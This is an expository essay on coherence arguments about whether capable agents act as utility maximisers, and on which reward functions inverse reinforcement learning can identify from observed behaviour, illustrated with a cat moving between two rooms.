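In February 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what the outcomes in a coherence argument are supposed to be. They might be states (snapshots of the world at one moment) or trajectories (complete courses of events). In his example, someone pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, so she spends $150 to end up where she started. Her preferences form a cycle if they concern only which city she is in, but they need not if they concern trajectories, because she may like making round trips.

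Ngo finds problems with defining utility over states and with defining it over trajectories. Utility over states leaves out some ordinary aims. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and no snapshot of the world can show whether that has happened, because records get lost or falsified. Shah offered him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. But if utility can depend on trajectories, any observed behaviour is coherent.

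A money pump is hard to demonstrate even with utility over states, because people never return to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip. We usually call someone inconsistent if she refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, but accepting it then leads to a slightly different state, in which she remembers having refused. An observer has to ignore such differences to find a cycle, and the axioms don't specify which ones to ignore. Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead use Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness.

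A commenter on Ngo's argument proposed counting two trajectories as the same outcome if the difference is unlikely to matter to any process that shapes agents, such as a company training an AI system. Presumably nobody cares which random pattern a robot twitches in, so all such patterns would count as the same outcome, and no utility function on outcomes could favour the one that the robot followed. Broome's rule for splitting outcomes depends on what it is rational to care about, whereas this one depends on what certain people and processes do care about, which we can investigate. Under this rule, a utility function can still rank the robot's twitching as best, but only if it ranks every other random pattern equally high.

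### Selection for later outcomes

Yudkowsky replied under Shah's post years later, probably in 2025 or 2026, since the exchange mentions reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a recent way of training language models on tasks with checkable results. He said Shah had missed how the argument works. Almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will give poor grades to strategies that run in circles. He argued that evolution has had a similar effect, which is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want. We can always invent a preference for going in circles, but training and evolution select against agents that act on it.

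Suppose a training program scores each agent by the cents it has left plus a fixed amount for its final fruit. An agent that makes all three swaps scores three less than one that keeps its apple, so training will favour keeping the apple, whatever either agent values. Yudkowsky's reply thus adds the restriction that the score depends on how things end, which is supported by how developers train their systems. With this restriction, we have good reason to expect that a trained agent won't waste cents in situations like those in training, but we can infer less about situations the program never scored. We also can't conclude that the agent values outcomes, because a utility function that rewards the action "keep the apple" fits the same behaviour.

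Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's argument needs two premises, that outcomes are what matter to the agent and that a highly competent agent of this kind will behave dangerously, for instance by gathering power. This commenter took Shah's point to be that the first premise is necessary, and Yudkowsky's remarks about training to be an argument for it. A third participant objected that the term "coherence arguments" covers a wide range, many of which do imply goal-directed behaviour. The commenter answered that people had consistently used the term for arguments about how an effective agent's preferences fit together, not for predictions about how companies will train AI.

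The commenter's example was a pretend stock market in a classroom. The pupils don't care about ending with lots of pretend money, but they love making the prices show funny numbers such as 67. This creates many easy opportunities for guaranteed profit, contrary to what the coherence theorems would lead us to expect. The third participant replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving most of the trading to people who follow coherent procedures. A market therefore pushes towards coherence even if nobody in it wants to be coherent.

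For example, if a share will pay 50 and a pupil buys it for 67 to set the price, she loses 17 to the seller. She can't do this indefinitely, even though she has lost nothing by her own standard. But the money will move to coherent traders only if there are some and the teacher doesn't keep handing out more. To apply the reply to AI systems, we would need evidence that they will compete for resources in a similar way. The commenter accepted that markets have some such effect, but said the dispute is about whether an advanced AI will care almost only about outcomes.

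Competition may also remove fewer kinds of incoherence than the theorems rule out. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that competition explains why nobody can drain resources from the systems that control them. The same speaker sees no similarly strong reason for a system to avoid path-dependent preferences, where the trades it accepts depend on how it reached its current position.

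Suppose two partners jointly own an apple. One much prefers apples, the other much prefers pears, and they swap only if both agree. They won't swap their apple for a pear and a cent, and if they had started with a pear, they wouldn't have swapped it for an apple and a cent. If they value money, no utility function on fruit and cents fits both refusals, yet no trader can take their money through a cycle of trades. The other speaker in the dialogue expects powerful AI systems not to pass up free gains. The partners would miss one if they refused to swap their apple for a pear when the next trader was offering an apple and two cents for a pear. They could avoid this by planning ahead, so how much coherence we should expect depends on how far ahead they look and what offers they are likely to meet.

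### Grace on pressure towards coherence

Grace, writing in March 2021, accepts that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but argues that coherence could still make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce its behaviour, not on whether an observer can rationalise what it does. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. The second car will probably move once the couple resolve their disagreement.

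Grace also imagines an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants a good membership and low costs, and weighs them differently in each comparison, both the assistant and its designers have a reason to change it. It may also lose out to more coherent competitors.

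Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on the whole. An agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls will probably settle on a value of about 12, and is unlikely to start caring about an exact sequence of red and blue purchases. Once it stops working against itself, it will also waste less and pursue its original aims more effectively. Grace presents these as plausible hypotheses and doesn't measure how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

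AI Impacts lists four conditions that roughly need to hold for this pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to alter its preferences. The third could fail if the agent concludes that, because each swap was good, losing the money was good too.

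Grace adds the restriction that only preferences the agent really has count, and she expects these to concern ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. The conflicted couple's car looks the same as the other one until it moves, so evidence for such preferences has to come from inside the agent or from how it changes. An agent that consistently values red balls more highly on Tuesdays has no internal conflict and nothing to correct, but its owner may still want to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have.

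Shah replied that how far the argument applies depends on how the agent is built. He doubted that a very capable expert system, or the language model GPT-3, is accurately described as caring about things. He also said his own argument alone shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how likely people are to build goal-directed systems.

### When a utility function helps to predict behaviour

In December 2019 Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but suggested a different connection between utility and goals, in which behaviour is goal-directed when modelling the agent as maximising expected utility is the most efficient way to predict it. We usually predict a chess program by asking what we would do if we wanted to win, because that is easier than working through its code by hand. For the twitching robot, however, a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts just as well as one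 that models the whole world and a utility function, and it is much shorter. Fernandez's criterion favours simple utility functions, because one that merely lists what the agent did doesn't make its behaviour easier to predict.

Shah objected that the model an observer finds easiest may reflect the observer's ignorance. Many people without technical expertise find it easiest to think of a laptop as pursuing a goal, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez's alternative criterion, the length of the shortest program that predicts the behaviour, depends less on the observer, but it still depends partly on the programming language.

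A commenter on Shah's post also doubted that anyone could physically build an agent with an effectively random policy over histories. If the agent makes one of two observations at each step, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible observation sequences after 100 steps, far too many to store a separate random action for each. This makes Shah's third agent impractical over long runs. The twitching robot could still be built, since it needs only a motor and a random number generator.

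### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Knowing everything an agent would have done in other circumstances makes its behaviour harder to rationalise, as another reviewer of Shah's post argued and Shah agreed, but only if something limits what utility may depend on. Without such a limit, utility can be the function U* over histories, which fits any complete policy that doesn't randomise. Counterfactual behaviour can conflict with a utility function only when the same outcome is available in more than one way.

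In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent that lives in a deterministic world and values only the state at a final time. Under this restriction, coherence arguments can constrain behaviour. Suppose the fruit buyer starts with an apple and three cents, knows which swaps are coming, and makes all three. An observer could suppose that she wants to get rid of her money. But if she would also refuse to give away three cents for nothing, no utility function of the final state can fit both choices unless she is indifferent between having the three cents and not having them. A utility function over histories can fit both, because giving money away and spending it on swaps are different histories.

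The observer needs a reason to believe that only the final state matters, and knowledge of a particular system can provide one. The reviewer gave the example of *E. coli* bacteria, which have to use limited resources efficiently as they swim in search of food, and expected the theorems to yield substantial predictions about them that might turn out to be false. Shah agreed that it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource in a particular system, and that the theorems have content in such cases. If an observer decides beforehand that energy is what matters, a bacterium that kept wasting it by swimming in circles would count against the prediction, even though some utility function over histories would still fit everything it did.

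## Which reward functions fit one policy in one known environment?

Many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour even when an observer has watched long enough to know the agent's whole policy, knows how the environment responds to every action, and assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the optimal policy that minimises it. How many reward functions fit depends on whether the agent always takes the best action or is only more likely to take better ones.

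### Agents that always take the best action

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, studied rewards that depend only on the state. Let π be a policy that takes one action in each state, and let V^π(s) be the expected discounted total from following π from state s onwards. The agent gets the reward for its present state whatever it does, so its action matters only through where it leads. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every state s and every action a,

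Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), with the sums over all s′.

If this condition failed in some state, the agent could gain by taking action a there once and then returning to the policy. If it holds in every state, V^π satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. The only solution to that equation is the optimal value function, so no other policy does better.

Ng and Russell stated the condition in terms of the reward itself. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, and P_a the table when it takes action a everywhere. V^π equals R + γP_πV^π, which gives V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The condition becomes

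(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

A reward of zero in every state always satisfies this, because both sides are then zero. So does any other constant.

Suppose a cat lives in a house with two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay or switch rooms, and it always goes to B and stays there. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If each step in A is worth x and each step in B is worth y, then V(B) = 10y and V(A) = x + 9y. The condition requires V(B) to be at least V(A), so y must be at least x. The observer learns only that B is no worse than A. Rewards of 0 and 1 for A and B fit, as do −50 and 3, or 7 and 7. The sum of any two reward functions that fit also fits.

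Ng and Russell chose the reward among these that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If the observer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, for example, the widest margin comes from −1 in A and 1 in B. The observer, not the cat, supplies both the limit and the preference for wide margins. Rawat and Rust report a later finding that this method amounts to choosing the most probable reward for an observer who expects most rewards to be close to zero. They also describe an objection by Brian Ziebart and colleagues that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so an observer shouldn't expect them to beat every alternative.

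### Agents that choose by softmax

Suppose instead that the cat switches on 80% of the occasions when it is in A, and stays on 80% of the occasions when it is in B. The usual model for such behaviour is the exponential one used earlier, which computer scientists call softmax. It makes the probability of an action depend on the action's value Q(s, a), which includes the value of the state that the action leads to:

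π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), with the sum over all actions b,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

Here E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The number λ, called the temperature, sets how random the behaviour is. As λ approaches zero, the agent almost always takes the best action.

Two fields reached this model from different assumptions. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its choice probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). To maximise the average of Q plus this bonus, the agent must make Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s) equal to the same value, V(s), for all actions, because otherwise it could gain by shifting probability between actions. This gives the softmax formula.

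In the dynamic discrete choice models that economists use, the agent always takes the best action, but the observer can't see all of its reasons. The hidden reasons add a random amount to the value of each action, drawn afresh each time from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching scales the two models give the same action values and the same policy, and therefore the same probabilities for everything the observer might record. So however long we watch the cat, we can't tell whether it varies its behaviour because it likes variety or because it sometimes smells a mouse. Rawat and Rust find the economists' account more natural for people, since it isn't clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy.

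### Every reward function that fits

The softmax model turns Ng and Russell's inequalities into equations, because the probabilities show how far apart the actions are in value as well as which is better. Since Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s) is equal to V(s) for every action, substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Any reward function that produces the policy must have this form, with V as its own value function. Cao and colleagues also prove the converse. The observer can choose any function V on the states, calculate r from the formula, and get a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy.

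Substituting this r into the definition of Q cancels the terms in γE[V(s′)] and leaves Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s). The formula for the value of a state then gives V(s) + λ log Σ π(b | s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to 1 and log 1 = 0. The chosen V therefore satisfies the equation for the value function. It is the only solution, because applying the equation to any two candidates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, whereas applying it to two solutions would leave the gap unchanged. These action values give the observed action probabilities. The proof requires only that the agent takes every action with positive probability.

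Now compare two reward functions that fit the same policy. If Φ is the difference between their value functions, the rewards differ by

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)].

Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 so that designers could add hints to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Suppose Φ is 0 in room A and 10 in room B. A cat that moves from A to B loses 9 units of reward now and gains 10 at the next step, which is worth 9 now at a discount factor of 0.9. If it stays in B, it loses another 9 at that next step and gains 10 at the step after. However the cat moves, these losses and gains cancel after discounting, except the gain for the room where it started, which it can't change.

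For an agent that always takes the best action, other changes besides shaping leave the policy optimal, such as doubling the reward. For a softmax agent with a known temperature, only shaping leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose each moment in B is worth 1.54 more to the cat than one in A. If that difference doubled, the cat would switch from A 94% of the time instead of 80%. But if the observer doesn't know the temperature, it could have doubled too, which would bring the rate back to 80%. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices can't distinguish the scale of the reward from the temperature, so they set the temperature to 1, as researchers usually do.

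Economists worked out much of this independently. John Rust built the softmax model of choice over time in 1987. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to calculate differences in action values from choice probabilities. In room A, for example, switching is worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than staying. Rust showed in 1994 that these differences don't determine the reward. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that any two rewards with the same choice probabilities differ by a potential. Cao and colleagues stated the result in reinforcement learning terms nearly two decades later.

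### The same cat with different motives

For the cat, let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9. The logarithms of its choice probabilities are log 0.2 = −1.61 and log 0.8 = −0.22. The table gives the rewards for three choices of V(B), with V(A) set to 0.

| Chosen V(B) | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 1.54 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
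| 10 | −1.61 | −9.22 | 0.78 | 8.39 |

In the last row, the reward for switching from A is −0.22 + 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.22. The reward for staying in B is −0.22 + 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.78, and for switching from B it is −1.61 + 10 − 0 = 8.39. We can check that these rewards produce the right behaviour by adding the discounted value of the next room. In A, staying is worth −1.61 and switching is worth −9.22 + 9 = −0.22. Their exponentials are 0.2 and 0.8, the cat's probabilities of staying and switching. In B, staying is worth 0.78 + 9 = 9.78 and switching is worth 8.39. The gap is again 1.39, so the cat is four times as likely to stay as to switch.

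With V(B) = 0, the cat seems to care about what it does, not where it is. It likes going through the flap when it is in A and sitting still when it is in B. With V(B) = 1.54, its actions have no rewards of their own, and it likes B better than A. With V(B) = 10, it seems to hate going to B and to be eager to leave. It still goes there for the rewards it can collect afterwards, and it usually stays because, if it returned to A, getting back to B would carry a penalty of 9.22.

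The cat's movements don't favour the second explanation over the other two, though most people would probably choose it. An observer who assumes that reward depends only on the room will choose it too.

The first explanation is the logarithm of the policy, the softmax version of the record function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that searching for a reward of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the data by maximum likelihood. With such a reward the value function is constant, so the cat has no reason to prefer one action to another based on what happens afterwards. Cao and colleagues argue that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent, because they treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

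### How a finer description adds freedom

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. The cat has four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves V(A) and V(B) free. Changing both by the same amount is harmless because it shifts every reward equally. For example, raising both by 10 adds 1 to every reward. The table could therefore set V(A) to 0.

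Now suppose the observer also records whether a lamp is on. The lamp is randomly on or off at each step, with equal probability, and the cat behaves the same either way. There are four states (each room with the lamp on or off) and eight rewards. The policy has four probabilities, but these are the original two repeated for each lamp setting. The number of free values has doubled from two to four.

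The observer can use the new freedom to explain the cat's behaviour with a reward function that gives it a strong preference for lamplight. Suppose V is 10 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, in both rooms. The average value of the next state is then always 5, so each reward is the logarithm of the choice probability, plus 5.5 when the lamp is on or minus 4.5 when it is off. Every action therefore has a reward 10 higher when the lamp is on than when it is off. This preference doesn't affect the cat's behaviour, because none of its actions affect the lamp.

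Labels that the cat can control add just as much freedom. Suppose the description includes the cat's previous action, and the observer sets V to 10 if that action was a switch and 0 if it was a stay. Each switch then lowers the cat's reward by 9 at once and raises it by 10 at the next step. This looks like a strong dislike of switching followed by relief, but the behaviour is the same as before. If the description includes every action since the start, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten actions from a known room, and the observer can choose a separate value of V for each. Letting the reward change with time has a similar effect. Cao and colleagues show that when the agent has a fixed number of steps, the observer can choose a separate value for each state at each step before the end.

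If an observer assumes in advance that reward can't depend on the lamp, the reward function again has only two free numbers. But the cat's behaviour can't justify that assumption, just as Maurice's choices couldn't show whether to treat two versions of staying home as one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results to infinite sets of states and actions, including uncountable ones such as the positions and speeds of a robot arm. The part of the reward function that the policy leaves undetermined is then a function on an infinite set.

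### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ambiguity need not matter to someone who only wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator, but it does matter to someone who wants to understand the demonstrator's preferences.

Their test is the condition for sufficient evidence described at the start: the observer's question must have the same answer under all reward functions that produce the same behaviour. For a softmax agent, this means adding an arbitrary shaping term to the reward and checking whether the answer changes. The table shows the results for four questions about the cat.

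| Chosen V(B) | Gain from moving to B for good rather than never leaving A | Chance of switching from A if the cat can no longer leave B | Chance of pushing at the flap in A if it is locked | Gain from starting in B rather than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.86 | 76% | 80% | 0 |
| 1.54 | 13.86 | 76% | 50% | 1.54 |
| 10 | 13.86 | 76% | 0.05% | 10 |

The first question is how two fixed policies compare in the same house. All three rewards give the same answer, because shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, the potential of the starting room. Van der Laan and colleagues use this fact to compare policies without knowing the true reward. They treat the logarithm of the observed policy as if it were the reward, and the differences between the policies' totals are correct.

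The second question is about behaviour nobody has observed. Suppose the owner puts a board in front of the flap in B, so the cat can no longer try to leave. Going to B is now irreversible, and all three rewards predict that the cat will switch from A slightly less often. They agree because the owner has removed an action without changing what the remaining actions do. Shaping still adds the same amount to the value of every available action in a room, so it doesn't affect the cat's choices among them. Rawat and Rust report that economists have identified whole classes of forecasts that don't depend on which of the fitting rewards is true.

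Locking the flap in A is different, because the cat can still push at it but pushing now leaves the cat where it is. With V(B) = 0, the cat likes pushing for its own sake and still does it 80% of the time. With V(B) = 1.54, it pushed only to reach B, so it now has no reason to prefer pushing to staying. With V(B) = 10, pushing carries a penalty that reaching B no longer offsets, and the cat pushes about once in 2,000 times. The three rewards were indistinguishable while the flap worked, but watching the cat after the change would help to distinguish them.

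Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. Their proof doesn't cover this table of rewards, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent reaches. If the cat pushes at a locked flap, it doesn't reach B, so their version subtracts nothing for B. The table subtracts reward whenever the cat pushes, because pushing used to lead to B every time. The observer calculated that amount from the old transition probabilities, so it is wrong once they change.

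Researchers disagree about whether to include rewards that depend on the landing state. Cao and colleagues leave them out because, in a fixed environment, only the average reward for each state and action affects behaviour. If the flap opened nine times in ten, a reward of 10 for getting through and 0 for failing would have the same effect as a reward of 9 for trying. Skalse and Abate include them and argue that leaving them out misses important structure. Both are right about the cases they have in mind. An observer interested only in the original house can ignore the landing state, but one who expects the flap to stick more often needs to know whether the cat values trying or succeeding.

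Skalse and Abate also consider Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose noisily now but value each action as if they would always choose the best one later. For these agents too, shaping adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so it leaves their behaviour unchanged.

An owner might care most about the last question in the table, whether the cat would be better off starting in B. The cat spends 80% of its time in B in the long run, but this doesn't show that it is happier there, because V(B) could be −10. The reward would then be 8.78 for going from A to B, −1.22 for each time the cat stays in B, and −11.61 for leaving. A cat lured into B by a treat and kept there by a penalty for leaving would move between the rooms exactly as this one does.

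## Which restrictions on the form of a reward function make it unique?

Even knowing that the cat leaves room A 80% of the time and stays in room B 80% of the time, an observer can still choose the value V of each room freely. The observer can narrow down the rewards that fit by assuming something about the reward's form. Several assumptions leave only one reward, at least up to an added constant, but they differ in whether any behaviour could contradict them. If no behaviour could contradict an assumption, a perfect fit is no evidence that it is true.

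### Setting the reward of one action to zero

Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state, usually at zero, which they call a normalisation. Suppose the observer sets the reward for staying to zero in both rooms. With a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, as before, the reward for staying in A is log 0.2 + V(A) − 0.9V(A). This is zero when V(A) is 16.09, and the same calculation for B gives V(B) = 2.23. The reward for switching from A is then −0.22 + 16.09 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 13.86, and the reward for switching from B is −13.86.

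The calculation works for any policy that takes every action with positive probability. If a₀ is the action with zero reward, the formula becomes

V(s) = −λ log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′)].

This is the equation for the total collected by an agent that always takes a₀ and gets −λ log π(a₀ | s) each time. It has exactly one solution, so exactly one normalised reward fits whatever the cat does, and no behaviour can contradict the normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues prove the same for any rule that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state.

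Choosing a single zero for the whole reward scale is harmless, but here the observer has chosen a separate zero for each room. This implies that the cat is as content to sit in A as in B. The table compares this normalisation with two others, and its last two columns give the chance that the cat leaves A after a change to its rewards.

| Convention | Staying in A, in B | Switching from A, from B | If each stay in A earns a treat worth 1 | If the rewards for switching halve |
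|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth 0 | 0, 0 | 13.86, −13.86 | 51% | 67% |
| Switching is worth 0 | −0.73, 0.73 | 0, 0 | 51% | 80% |
| Rewards in each room average 0 | −0.69, 0.69 | 0.69, −0.69 | 51% | 79% |

The three rewards differ only by potential shaping. The treat adds the same amount to each, so they still differ only by shaping and predict the same behaviour. Halving the rewards for switching also halves the shaping on those actions but not on staying, so the shaping no longer cancels out.

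Economists need to know which of their forecasts are like the first. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) provides a framework for checking this. The framework covers almost any forecast that applied economists make, including those about changes to the available options and changes to payoffs that don't just add a fixed amount. The paper applies it to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' use of land. In both cases, the observed choices determine some forecasts but not others.

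Rawat and Rust call the normalisation "far from innocuous" because a model with the wrong zero fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can still give bad forecasts. If the cat's reward is really 1.54 higher in B than in A, whatever it does there, it will push at a locked flap half the time. An observer who had set the reward for staying to zero would expect it to push almost every time.

Setting a reward to zero is sometimes justified. For example, a firm that has left a market earns nothing there. Van der Laan and colleagues also consider data that include measured rewards for actions chosen by a known rule. The observer can then set the average reward under that rule in each state to its measured value, which is a fact about the agent rather than a convention.

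### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose instead that the cat's reward depends only on which room it is in. It can then prefer switching to staying only because of where switching leads. In A, switching is four times as likely as staying, so log 4 = 1.39 must equal 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)), which makes V(B) 1.54 higher than V(A). The cat's choices in B give the same equation. From the formula, the reward in B is then also 1.54 higher than the reward in A, so the reward function is determined except for an added constant.

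The cat's choices in the two rooms require the same difference only because it stays in B exactly as often as it leaves A. If it stayed in B 60% of the time, its choices there would require a difference of log(0.6/0.4)/0.9 = 0.45, while its choices in A would still require 1.54, so no state-only reward would fit. A different temperature or discount factor wouldn't help, because it would rescale both numbers equally.

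If the agent chooses by softmax, its behaviour can therefore refute this restriction, and most policies would. With n states, only n − 1 differences between rewards matter, but specifying a policy takes at least n numbers when each state has at least two actions.

Cao and colleagues give the general test. A state-only reward fits if and only if there is a function V such that, for every state s and every pair of actions a and b,

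λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = γ(E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b]).

The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next step does not depend on the action taken, whatever the current state.

If the test fails, the suggested fallback is the V that comes closest by least squares. For the cat that stays in B 60% of the time, this makes V(B) 1.00 higher than V(A) and leaves switching worth 0.49 more than staying in either room. The cat would seem to like B and, to a lesser extent, going through the flap.

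When an action taken in a given state always has the same result, the observer can use a map of the environment to check whether the reward is unique. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. For example, rooms A and B are linked because the cat can reach either from A. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

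Fu, Luo and Levine published a similar condition in 2018, but Cao and colleagues object that it left the role of actions unclear. If an agent has only one action, which may lead to any state at random, all states are linked but an observer learns nothing by watching. When actions have random results, Cao and colleagues therefore also require the agent to have, in each state, at least as many different actions as states it might reach next.

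### Rewards that stay constant until a known end

Suppose the cat knows it has two moves left and doesn't care what happens after them. Its choice on the last move reflects only the immediate rewards. On the move before, it also considers which room it will be in for the last one. Comparing its choices on the two moves separates its liking for actions from its liking for rooms.

The previous section's three explanations of the cat's behaviour set V(A) to 0 and V(B) to 0, 1.54 and 10 respectively. With two moves left, all three predict that the cat leaves A 80% of the time. With one move left, they predict 80%, 50% and 0.05%, the same as when the flap is locked, because the cat's choice again affects only its immediate reward.

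This argument assumes that the reward function is the same on both moves. An observer who sees the cat make both moves from both rooms can test that assumption. If the log odds of choosing B over A change between the first move and the second by different amounts in the two rooms, no single reward function fits both moves.

For longer runs, Cao and colleagues require that there is a step at which the agent could be in any state, and that different sequences of actions make it spend sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. If such a reward exists, it is then unique up to a constant. When each action has only one possible result and the agent can stay where it starts, the run needs only one more step than it takes to reach the farthest state, so two steps are enough for the cat.

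If an agent can't stay in the same state, uniqueness may require a longer run. In one example, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. Round trips from A take two or three steps, and a run of seven steps is enough. Kim and colleagues proved uniqueness in 2021 for deterministic environments with a final reward of zero. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments and to any known final reward.

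The observer needs to know when the agent expects the run to end and how much the agent values the final state. If the cat expects to go on living in the house, it won't behave differently on the move the observer has chosen as the last. The observer also needs many short runs instead of one long one.

### Rewards built from chosen features

An observer may also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features. Suppose staying in A is worth 0, being in B adds one weight, and switching adds another. Weights of 1.20 for being in B and 0.49 for switching exactly fit the behaviour of the cat that stays in B 60% of the time.

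| Features allowed | Fits every policy in the house? | Are the weights unique? |
|---|---|---|
| Being in B | No | Yes |
| Being in B; switching | Yes | Yes |
| Being in B; leaving A; leaving B | Yes | No |

With one feature, the weight is unique and behaviour can refute the assumption. With two, the weights are still unique, but behaviour can no longer refute the assumption. With three, the observer can combine the features into a shaping term, so the weights are no longer unique.

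In general, the reward is unique up to a constant if no combination of the features equals a non-constant shaping term. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding rank test for an observer who watches two agents. They note that having fewer features makes identification easier.

Unique weights can still be wrong if the list of features is wrong. An observer who replaced "switching" with "leaving A" would also fit the 60% cat's behaviour exactly, with weights of 1.14 for being in B and 0.98 for leaving A. That behaviour gives no reason to prefer either list, but if the flap in A were locked, the first list would predict that the cat pushes at it 62% of the time, and the second 73%.

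### Aims that change over time

Sometimes an observer expects the agent's aims to change. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that explores, gets thirsty, looks for water and then goes home. If the reward may differ at every step, infinitely many rewards fit any behaviour. The paper suggests choosing the one that changes least often.

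The algorithm starts at the last step and finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. It then starts a new stretch and continues backwards. Checking whether one reward can explain a stretch requires solving a system of linear equations, and the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Shehab and colleagues prove that no other explanation has fewer changes. The proof depends on the fact that later events can't prevent a constant reward from explaining a stretch. If later events alter the values of the states at the end of the stretch, the observer can add the corresponding shaping term to the reward at every step of the stretch, which keeps the reward constant. The printed proof adjusts only the last step, which would make the reward vary, but adjusting every step repairs the proof.

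The minimum number of changes in the reward is unique, but their timing may not be. The algorithm places each change as early as possible, and another explanation with equally few changes may place some later. No behaviour can refute the preference for few changes, because a reward that changes at every step fits any behaviour. But if even the explanation with the fewest changes has one at nearly every step, the observer has reason to doubt that the agent's aims were steady.

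The method needs a lot of data because small errors in the estimated policy can look like changes in the agent's goal. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept any reward whose predictions match the observed frequencies to within a margin of error. At their confidence level of 99.99%, estimating the logarithm of a 20% probability to within 0.1 takes about 15,000 visits to the same state at the same step.

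The algorithm was tested on a grid of 25 cells, with runs of 50 steps and ten random rewards that each changed five times. The last column of the table shows how well the recovered stretches match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random guesses average 0.

| Recorded runs | Average changes found | Match with the true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
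| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With too little data, the algorithm found too few changes, so an agent can look steadier than it is.

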